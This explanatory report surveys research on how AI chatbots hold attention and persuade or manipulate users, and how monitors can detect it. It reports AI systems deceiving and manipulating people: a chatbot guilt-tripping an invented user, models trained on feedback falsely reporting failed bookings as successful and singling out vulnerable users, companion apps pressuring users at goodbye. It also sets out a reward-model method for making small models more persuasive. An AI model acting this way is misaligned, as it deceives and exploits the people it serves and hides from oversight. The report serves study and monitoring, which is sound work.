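# How AI systems capture attention and persuade users, and how people can monitor it

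## What attention capture, persuasion and manipulation mean

Chatbots built on large language models, which generate text in reply to what a person types, now answer questions, give advice and keep people company. Hundreds of millions of people encounter AI-generated content every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks. Much of this content's influence is harmless or useful, but a system can also hold people's attention for longer than suits them, or change their beliefs or actions by means they would object to if they noticed. Anyone who monitors AI systems for these effects needs terms that distinguish good arguments from tricks.

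In an invented conversation, Tom opens his bank's app and asks its chatbot what a fixed-rate savings account is. The chatbot explains that the account pays a set rate for a set term and charges a penalty for early withdrawal. So far it has only informed him. It then points out that £4,000 has sat in his current account for a year, that the fixed account pays 3 percentage points more, and that he would earn about £120 extra over twelve months. This is persuasion, meaning any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. It is rational persuasion because Tom can inspect the reasons and reject them. He rejects them because his car may need repairs. The chatbot then tells him that most fathers his age have already switched, that the rate may vanish tonight, and that a parent who cared about his daughter's future would not wait. None of this addresses his concern about the car, and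 the bank has set no deadline. This is manipulation, meaning persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. When Tom types that he is going to bed, the chatbot replies that it has enjoyed their talk and asks whether he really wants to leave before hearing about the mistake that costs savers the most.

That last message is an example of attention capture, which means drawing or keeping a person's attention on a system for longer, or more often, than their own purposes require. Researchers who study interfaces class it as a dark pattern, a design choice that steers users against their own interests or intentions. Monge Roffarello and colleagues reviewed 43 articles and found eleven common attention-capture patterns, according to the summary in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). Some are deceptive and plant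 a false belief, while others are seductive and tempt the user with short-term satisfaction, as the teaser about savers' mistakes does. The remark about enjoying the talk is relationship-seeking, behaviour that invites the user to treat the model as a friend or partner. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, coins the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for a class of designs it found in them.

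### Manipulation and its neighbours

The definitions of persuasion used here are based on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Persuasion, which a person can at least in theory resist, includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rationally persuasive output is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Because these definitions depend on what an output is likely to do, applying them doesn't require deciding whether a model intends anything.

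| Form of influence | How it works | In Tom's case |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject | The £120 calculation |
| Manipulation | Exploits biases and shortcuts, or misrepresents information | Guilt about his daughter |
| Deception, a special case of manipulation | Causes a false belief | The made-up deadline |
| Coercion | Forces the choice with a threat or an irresistible incentive | A threat to freeze his current account |
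| Exploitation | Takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances | Poor terms, because he reads English badly |
| Nudging | Changes how the options appear and leaves them all open | A ticked box beside "open account" |

These categories overlap in places. Manipulation need not involve deception, since guilt can move Tom without giving him a false belief. Coercion is open while manipulation is usually covert, yet El-Sayed and colleagues list threats among their manipulative strategies. Nudging is the hardest to classify. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes it from manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 scheme includes defaults and anchoring (an opening figure that pulls later judgements towards it) among the mechanisms of AI persuasion, and gives them an intermediate risk of harm because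 some ways of arranging a choice hide the most important information.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish process harm, the wrong of manipulating someone at all, from outcome harm, the damage that follows if the manipulation succeeds. Tom suffers only process harm if he ignores the guilt trip and goes to bed, but he suffers both if he locks his money away and then pays a penalty to mend the car. Philosophers call manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against an act even when other considerations outweigh it. Rational persuasion carries no process harm in this scheme, but it can still lead to damage, as when someone follows sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal and the child has an unknown allergy.

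An observer can monitor the process of manipulation by looking for tactics in the text, but judging the outcome requires knowing about the user. Advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight, and a developer often cannot tell which of them is reading. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure the process through propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and the outcome through efficacy, which is how far its messages change beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group.

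### Why the line is hard to draw

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to sustain in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session. An observer could still separate the coach's facts from the shaming. A one-sided selection of true facts is harder to classify, because no single sentence is at fault. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a conservative German newspaper, which reported that only half of those surveyed thought the public broadcaster ARD politically balanced and that 22% thought it leaned left. The newspaper left out the 19% who thought it conservative. Both published figures were correct, but a reader would still get a false picture of public opinion.

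A chatbot could do this to Tom by quoting the interest rate without mentioning the penalty. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) defines cherry-picking as presenting only the facts that support one narrative and omitting contrary information that was readily available. That definition helps, but short answers and ordinary advocacy also leave facts out. The best test is probably whether the missing fact could have changed the person's decision, and to apply it a reviewer has to know the subject as well as the transcript.

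The problem is practical because facts persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Of the eight persuasion strategies they gave to models, supplying information and evidence was the most effective. The prompting and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Effective AI persuasion can therefore look like rational persuasion, and a monitor who looks only for guilt-tripping and threats will miss it.

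Other researchers define manipulation by concealment. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) identifies it by a covert objective, such as selling an upgrade or retaining a customer, behind a stated intention to help. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise stresses that manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions. By that standard, even the £120 calculation would be suspect if the bank had told its chatbot to push fixed accounts and not disclose it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that nudges a user to stand up. The agent is serving the user if it does so because their vital signs suggest a health risk, but may be exploiting them if its main reason is to satisfy an insurer's compliance rule. The message is the same in both cases, so a transcript can't distinguish them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers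 still disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation. EU law adds a narrower definition based on significant harm.

### Three origins of influence

An AI system may influence users because someone has instructed it to. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its models to behave, distinguishes operators, who build products on a model, from the users who talk to it. Tom's bank is an operator, and it steers the chatbot through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* calls the operator a "developer" and ranks its instructions below the platform's and above the user's. The company that makes the model can give instructions too. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball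 and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite the episode to illustrate the fear that whoever controls a chatbot could steer what millions of people believe. Their own experiment is a clear example of influence by instruction, because they told a chatbot to argue quietly against each participant's view of universal basic income.

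A company can influence users without promoting any message, by choosing a measure of engagement and designing its product to increase it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft. Its makers explicitly optimised it for the number of conversation turns per session, which reached 23, compared with an average of nine in text conversations between people.

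Influence can also be a side effect of training. After its initial training, a model goes through post-training, which shapes how it behaves in conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. Developers first fine-tune a base model on examples of ideal replies. Then they run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals rate them, and the developers update the model to make highly rated replies more likely.

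One source of such ratings is a reward model, which scores possible replies. People pick the reply they prefer from each pair, and the model learns to give scores whose differences predict those choices. In the widely used Bradley-Terry version, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A's score is one point higher.

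If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model scores agreement highly, and training on those scores produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF stands for "reinforcement learning from human feedback".) In their idealised account, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β × score), then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. A higher β means that training favours high-scoring replies more strongly. As a made-up example, suppose a base model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its replies and corrects it in the rest, with endorsements scoring 1 and corrections 0. The rate of endorsement rises to 54% when β is 1 and 76% when β is 2. If the base model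 had never endorsed the belief, the rate would stay at zero, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero.

OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, unintentionally made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports a worse result with simulated users. Even when only 2% of them were vulnerable to manipulation, models trained on user feedback learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest.

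These origins can overlap. A click on a thumbs-up measures what users like and is also a training signal, and Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately used a reward model to choose the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies at every turn. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that outsiders such as advertisers and tool providers can also shape an agent's behaviour. Investigators still benefit from asking about origin, because it affects where they can find evidence. Evidence of an instruction is in the system prompt, evidence of a design for engagement is in the company's product targets, and evidence of a side effect of training is in the reward signals.

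### How researchers measure an effect

Experiments on persuasion depend on a randomised control group. Researchers randomly assign some participants to a persuasive conversation and others to no conversation or one on a neutral subject. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a clear difference between them afterwards is due to the persuasion. Comparing the same people's answers before and after would not be enough, because answers also change for other reasons.

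Many studies ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and report the gap between the groups' averages in percentage points. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), randomly chosen laypeople shifted their partners 4.7 points relative to a neutral chat, and AI shifted them 8.2 points more than the laypeople did. An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved ten points or that one person in ten moved a hundred. Relative figures can also make a difference sound larger than it is in points. Hackenburg and colleagues found the information strategy 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction, with shifts of 10.6 and 8.3 points respectively.

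Researchers convert effects into standard deviations to compare studies that use different scales. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale, and that one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about half a point. They also recast the results as a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, in which covert persuasion shifted the vote share by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert shift, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the true shift could have been zero.

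Odds ratios suit yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone signs a petition. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If one in five people in a control group change sides, the odds are 0.25; if one in three do so after talking to an AI, the odds are 0.5, and the odds ratio is 2. The share of people who changed sides rose by two-thirds, but readers often take a ratio of 2 to mean that it doubled. A ratio of 1.0 means no difference from the comparison group, so its meaning depends on what that group did. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the comparison group read cards that favoured one side, so a ratio of 1.0 would mean that the AI did no better than the cards.

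### Where people can watch

Before release, the developer's own testers monitor the system, sometimes along with outside red teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour. After release, watching how the system behaves and affects people is called post-deployment monitoring, or post-market monitoring in EU documents. Company staff do most of it because they have the conversation records. Users can report what happens to them, and outside researchers and regulators depend heavily on what the company shares.

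The GPT-4o update shows why one of these posts cannot replace the other. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. Staff recognised the sycophancy from early use and user feedback, and began to withdraw the update four days after its rollout started.

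The last place to watch is where a doctor, caseworker or bank adviser makes a decision. Many organisations put a human in the loop there, which means a person must review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. These reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the system they are checking can also persuade them. Suppose Tom's bank requires an adviser to approve each new fixed account, and the adviser works from a summary the chatbot wrote. If the summary includes the £120 but leaves out the car, the adviser will approve the account for the same reasons Tom opened it.

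## How AI systems hold attention

Many of the techniques that website and game designers used to keep people from leaving before chatbots existed also apply to chatbots. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) draws on hundreds of earlier lists of dark patterns to identify 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots. The paper, published in May 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties nonprofit, sorts them into five groups, all of which can affect how long people stay.

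| CDT's group | How it can hold attention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Leaving is difficult or costs the user something | Accounts that are hard to delete |
| Informationally misleading design | The user overrates what the service can offer | Replika's promise of "a companion that truly cares" |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | The session has no natural end | Teasers, daily streaks, unpredictable rewards |
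| False social and emotional connection | Leaving feels like letting someone down | A chatbot that acts hurt at a goodbye |
| Incentivised and coercive monetisation | The user has to pay to finish or keep something | Blurred "romantic selfies" that turn out to need a paid plan |

A reviewer can use the list to decide where to look, but not to judge how common a pattern is. Joshi and colleagues built it from the literature and illustrate many of the patterns with single examples. For some they have no example. For example, they know of no company that targets users at vulnerable moments, though they think a system optimised for engagement could end up doing so. The groups also overlap. They list sycophancy under misleading design in their summary and under false connection in the main text, so anyone counting patterns by group has to pick one.

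Joshi and colleagues point out that a dark pattern can emerge in a chatbot without any designer intending it. Somebody decides where each button on a website goes, but a language model generates a chatbot's replies, and its developers can't foresee them all. A chatbot might beg a user to stay because its training data included novels, which contain plenty of manipulation, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) noted, or because earlier users rewarded such replies. The company can still be responsible. Some platforms show patterns that others lack, which Joshi and colleagues take as a sign that design choices often contribute. A monitor still has to read what the chatbot writes, even if the system prompt contains no instruction to keep users talking.

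### Feeds that learn from clicks

A recommender system chooses what to show next by predicting what the user will do with each item. It logs clicks, skips and viewing time, ranks new items by predicted response, shows the top few, and adds the results to its training data. Suppose Tom opens a video app to learn how to mend a dripping tap. The system predicts a 50% chance that he will watch a two-minute repair video and a 30% chance that he will watch a ten-minute film of a bridge collapsing. If it ranks by expected viewing time, the repair video scores 1 minute (0.5 × 2) and the bridge film scores 3 minutes (0.3 × 10), so it ranks the film first without accounting for why Tom opened the app.

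Other features of a feed rely on habit and curiosity. Auto-play starts the next video unless the user acts, and infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where people used to stop. Unpredictable rewards keep people checking because the next item might be a good one. Joshi and colleagues argue that chatbots are already unpredictable in this way, since the same question can get a dull answer or a delightful one, and that a company could strengthen the effect by making replies more random. They give no example of a company doing so. They have firmer evidence on daily rewards. Replika, a companion app, gives users who log in on consecutive days rewards to spend on clothes or furniture for their companion.

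The best evidence about a feed is the quantity it uses to rank items, but outsiders rarely see it. Usage logs can help by showing how long people keep watching after finding what they searched for, and how often chatbot users ask for the same reply again. If many visits last a few seconds and fall just before a streak expires, people are probably coming back for the reward rather than the conversation.

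### Training on approval

Companies that run recommender systems routinely retrain them on what users do. Training a chatbot on its users' ratings applies the same method to conversation. People like agreement and good news, so this training rewards the chatbot for providing them. In a 2024 experiment, Williams and Carroll tested how strong this effect could become by repeatedly retraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

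Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and the model learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model identified them from cues in their background descriptions.

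The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the manipulation but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but the model sometimes still manipulated users in subtler ways. Many of the manipulative models scored little or no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before training.

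Language models played the users in the experiment, and Williams and Carroll concede that one of their scenarios is unrealistic. The results therefore show that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial training does. A milder form has reached the public in a sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The experiment also measured approval rather than time, so it doesn't show how much longer people talk to a chatbot that agrees with them.

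A monitor can look for this by sending the same request from invented users who differ only in how dependent they seem, and by checking the chatbot's claims against its tool records, which would show a failed booking. The wording of the requests also needs to vary, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026) that how a user phrases their input affects how sycophantic the reply is.

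### Replies without a stopping point

A chatbot can also prolong a conversation by ending each answer with an invitation to continue. Joshi and colleagues found that Claude and ChatGPT frequently close with a follow-up question or a suggested next step, and more recently with teasers, such as an offer to reveal something if the user asks. The user can accept with one word, and a teaser also makes the user curious about what was left out.

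Many follow-ups are useful. If Tom asks a chatbot about his tap, it may need to know what kind he has. But if it lists four steps and then offers to reveal the mistake that ruins most repairs, it has held back part of the answer he asked for. A reviewer can count how many replies end with an offer and how many of those offers are for something that belonged in the reply. Safeguards are worth checking too. After a long session, ChatGPT sometimes shows a pop-up suggesting a break, but in the version Joshi and colleagues examined, "keep chatting" was a large black button, while the option to leave was plain text reading "This was helpful".

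A company can easily log how long and how often people use a chatbot, but it usually can't tell whether they meant to stay. The main exception is when a user says goodbye, which shows that they intend to leave.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. A search of chat records for 60 farewell phrases, such as "gtg" and "talk to you later", found them in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on the wellness app Flourish and 23.2% of 2,650 on the older chatbot Cleverbot. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and more than half of the most engaged ones did.

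The researchers then audited six companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. Scripts running GPT-4o played the users, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, which is run by a public benefit corporation, used none. The study's headline rate of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the rate to 31%. The tactics appeared in new, short conversations, so they didn't depend on a long relationship with the user.

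To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 US adults talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion built for the study, and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with a randomly chosen message, either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative responses, and participants could leave immediately or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a single exchange from a fictional company's app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines results from the audit and both experiments.

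| Tactic | Wording in the experiments | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time after the reply | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | (for comparison) | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
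| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

The audit's percentages for each tactic are shares of the manipulative replies only, and they add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. Emotional neglect appeared in about 8% of all replies from the five apps that used any tactic. Joshi and colleagues' summary of the study could easily lead a reader to think it appeared in 21% of all those replies.

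Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye, and hinting at something unsaid kept them longest. De Freitas and colleagues report engagement increases of "up to 14×", but only the number of messages rose by roughly that much, from 0.23 to 3.60 per person. Time spent rose about sixfold, by 82 seconds.

Curiosity drove the response to the unfinished message, while anger led people to send more messages without staying longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In 43%, the person was polite about it, and one told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the unfinished message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. After the longer chats, the message raised curiosity from 52 to 68 points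 out of 100 and left enjoyment at about 57.

Restraint and emotional neglect made people much more eager to quit the app and warn others about it, and more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. The unfinished message had no significant effect on any of these, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. If companies respond only to complaints and cancellations, they may drop the first two tactics and keep the unfinished message, which was the most effective.

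Participants only stated what they intended to do about an imaginary company, and nobody in the study cancelled anything. Those who talked to Jessie were paid and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had less reason to leave than someone who needs to sleep. A company could still easily check for the effect by searching its logs for farewells, labelling the replies, and comparing how long people stay after each kind of reply. This method would miss everyone who leaves without saying goodbye.

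### Human-like and relationship-seeking language

The clingier replies to a goodbye work because people respond socially to things that talk, even when they know they are talking to software. Joshi and colleagues call it "playacting" when a chatbot describes films it has "watched" or acts disappointed when a user leaves. Some people want this from a companion and are very upset when they lose it. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study in which some users grieved after an update changed their companion's personality. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one user called it "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". We can't tell from these cases whether the chatbot's manner created the attachment, because people who want a companion seek out chatbots that behave like one.

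In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), AISI researchers and their colleagues asked 2,026 UK adults to talk to a randomly assigned version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how strongly they sought a relationship through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal matters or UK policy) and whether the model could see earlier chats.

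The researchers controlled the model's manner with a steering vector. Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, v, that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely when added at one layer and less likely when subtracted. They varied the strength of this behaviour by adding λ × v, with λ set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A written instruction would have been easier for users to undo. In the researchers' tests, when users asked a model that had been instructed to be warm to act more like a tool, its relationship-seeking score fell by about four points on a ten-point scale. The score of a strongly steered model changed by less than a quarter of a point.

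After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by about 3 points over the month, and the rest of the change came from rising ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones. People did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Their mood was slightly better after each conversation with these versions, but this advantage also faded. By the end of the month, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

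Attachment grew over the same period. Each week the researchers asked how sad people felt when their conversations ended. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It rose in every group, but faster with the warmer versions, and most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Meanwhile, people felt less understood by the model. Those who used relationship-seeking models also ended the month 6 points more interested in future AI companionship.

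Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking". They found that over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more but like it less. Some people would fit this pattern through chance variation in their answers, so the comparison between groups is more informative. About one additional person fitted the pattern for every 20 who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The difference was one additional person for every 12 when comparing people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking model to people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

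The evidence so far is too weak to liken the pattern to addiction, as Gausen (2025) did in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review which concluded that the 12 studies it covered don't show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The trial measured sadness at the end of short, paid conversations. Because the researchers fixed the schedule, the trial can't show whether relationship-seeking makes people spend more time with a chatbot.

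In the trial, moderate warmth, at a λ of 0.5, produced the most attachment, while the most effusive version put people off, so a reviewer who searches only for declarations of love will miss the more effective style. Kirk and colleagues had an AI judge score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.27. Companies should also survey the same users repeatedly, because single-session ratings, which developers typically train on, measure relationship-seeking when it is most appealing. Raising λ from −1.5 to 1.5 also increased the model's sycophancy from 37% to 89% on the researchers' measure.

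### Memory and personalisation

A chatbot with memory carries details from one conversation to the next. This saves people from repeating themselves but also gives them something to lose if they leave. Joshi and colleagues cite a researcher who switched off ChatGPT's data-consent option and lost two years of work. They warn that a company could make users pay to keep a companion's memories, though they haven't seen one do it. They also describe a risk of "hyper-personalization", in which a chatbot adapts its appeals to a user's personality or reuses whatever has worked on that user before.

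The AISI trial found little evidence that memory alone holds people's attention. Among participants whose model could see earlier chats, 84% thought it was personalised, compared with 33% of the rest, but they found it no more engaging or likeable. Memory moved their view of the AI by only 3 points on a 100-point scale from tool to friend. Participants also thought relationship-seeking models were more personalised, although they weren't. However, a month of scheduled chats is weak evidence about someone with years of personal conversations stored in one app, and the participants had no rival service to switch to.

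Monitors inside a company can read what a chatbot has stored about a user and check when it brings up those details. A user's divorce may be relevant when the chatbot is helping with a tenancy form, but monitors should investigate if it mentions the divorce when the user tries to cancel a subscription. Testers can also send the same goodbye message to two copies of a chatbot, one with a stored history and one without, and compare the replies.

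### When long use is a sign of capture

Attention capture depends on what the person wanted, so it can't be measured by time spent alone. Someone may want to spend two hours on a tax return with a chatbot, but not the 90 seconds they linger after saying goodbye. Comparing heavy users with light ones, as the OpenAI–MIT study of emotional use did, doesn't show whether a chatbot captured their attention either, because the two groups may have differed from the start. In the AISI trial, people who were already heavy AI users reported 11 points more sadness at the end of conversations than people who had rarely or never used AI, and the researchers found no sign that this difference depended on the kind of chatbot they were given.

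Experiments on single features are more informative. A company could remove teasers for a random half of its users and compare how many tasks each group finishes and how long they take. If users without teasers finish as much in less time, the extra time spent by the other group benefited the company, not the users. If users without teasers keep coming back for information that the teased follow-up would have given them, the follow-up was useful. Repeated surveys add another check, because users who want a product more over time but like it less are probably not getting lasting value from it.

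Researchers can also study the effects of AI assistants by having people stop using them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 US ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants and used software to block more than thirty such products. About half, chosen at random, stopped for two weeks, and the rest stopped for one day. Most used AI mainly for productivity, so their long sessions might seem harmless. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Their emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

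Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the daily minutes they had spent on AI did not predict the size of the fall. A monitor who flagged users by daily minutes would therefore have picked out the wrong people. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, although early adopters may also differ from newcomers in other ways.

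The participants may still have benefited from using AI. Their working hours stayed the same without it, but the researchers did not measure how much work they got done. A useful assistant can still replace a conversation with a colleague, which is a loss even if no one designed the product to hold attention. The participants also knew they were abstaining and had agreed to do so for $40 a week, which would have excluded anyone who couldn't bear to stop.

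How much people use AI after they regain access may be better evidence of capture, because those who had been using it more than they wanted might cut down. Two weeks after the experiment, the participants who had abstained for longer reported using AI less than the comparison group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in actual use was not statistically significant.

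## How conversation with an AI changes beliefs

A chatbot that holds someone's attention has more time to argue with them. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes such arguments persuasive, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK politics, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

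To test whether conversation is more persuasive than a static message, the researchers gave some participants a 200-word persuasive message from the same model instead. Conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 percentage points further than the message did (41% more), and conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points further (52% more). Nine minutes of chat probably contained more argument than the 200-word message, so the gain may come from the amount of argument as much as from dialogue. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller US study, reports that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

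Some of the change lasted. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

### Model size and post-training

Bigger models persuade better, but not by much. For every tenfold increase in the computation used in a model's initial training, its effect grew by about 1.6 points. The relationship held when the researchers gave open models of different sizes identical chat training, but they could not detect it among companies' finished models, which differ in post-training as well as size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although outside estimates suggest both are much larger. In a direct comparison, it also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is estimated to be the same size, by 3.5 points. That is more than the 3.2 points the researchers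 estimate a hundredfold increase in computation would add. A developer who measures persuasion only when launching a new model could therefore miss a large change in a routine update.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment taught models to imitate successful persuaders, but it added only 0.3 points, which could be chance. Choosing among several replies with a reward model worked better, adding 2.3 points to the effect of open models. Companies usually train reward models on which replies people prefer, whereas this one predicts how far a reply will change someone's belief. The method has five steps:

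1. The researchers gather 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade someone, along with that person's attitude ratings.
2. They fine-tune a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how persuasive it will turn out to be.
3. In a new conversation, each time the participant sends a message, the persuading model writes at least 12 candidate replies (20 in the last experiment).
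4. The reward model reads the conversation so far with each candidate added, and scores the candidate by its predicted effect on this participant.
5. The system sends the reply with the highest score, discards the others, and repeats the process at the next turn.

Suppose Tom has told his bank's chatbot that he may need his savings for car repairs. The chatbot drafts three replies. The first repeats the interest rate, the second explains how to keep £1,000 aside for the garage, and the third changes the subject. If the reward model predicts that the second will persuade Tom most, he sees only that one. This selection doesn't change the model that writes the replies, so a tester who examined that model without the selection step would find an ordinary chatbot.

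The gain from this method depends on how much the candidate replies vary in their effects and how accurately the reward model scores them. As an idealised case, suppose the candidates' true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and the reward model's scores correlate with those effects at ρ. The top-scoring reply of 12 then beats the average reply by about 1.63 × ρ × σ, and the top-scoring reply of 20 by about 1.87 × ρ × σ. Writing eight more candidates adds only 15% to the gain, and a model whose replies are all alike (σ near zero) gains almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models improved by only 0.6 points on average because their replies may be more consistent, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

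The method helped weak models most. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone could therefore make a persuasive chatbot without using a leading company's model or being subject to its safeguards.

### Why the number of claims matters

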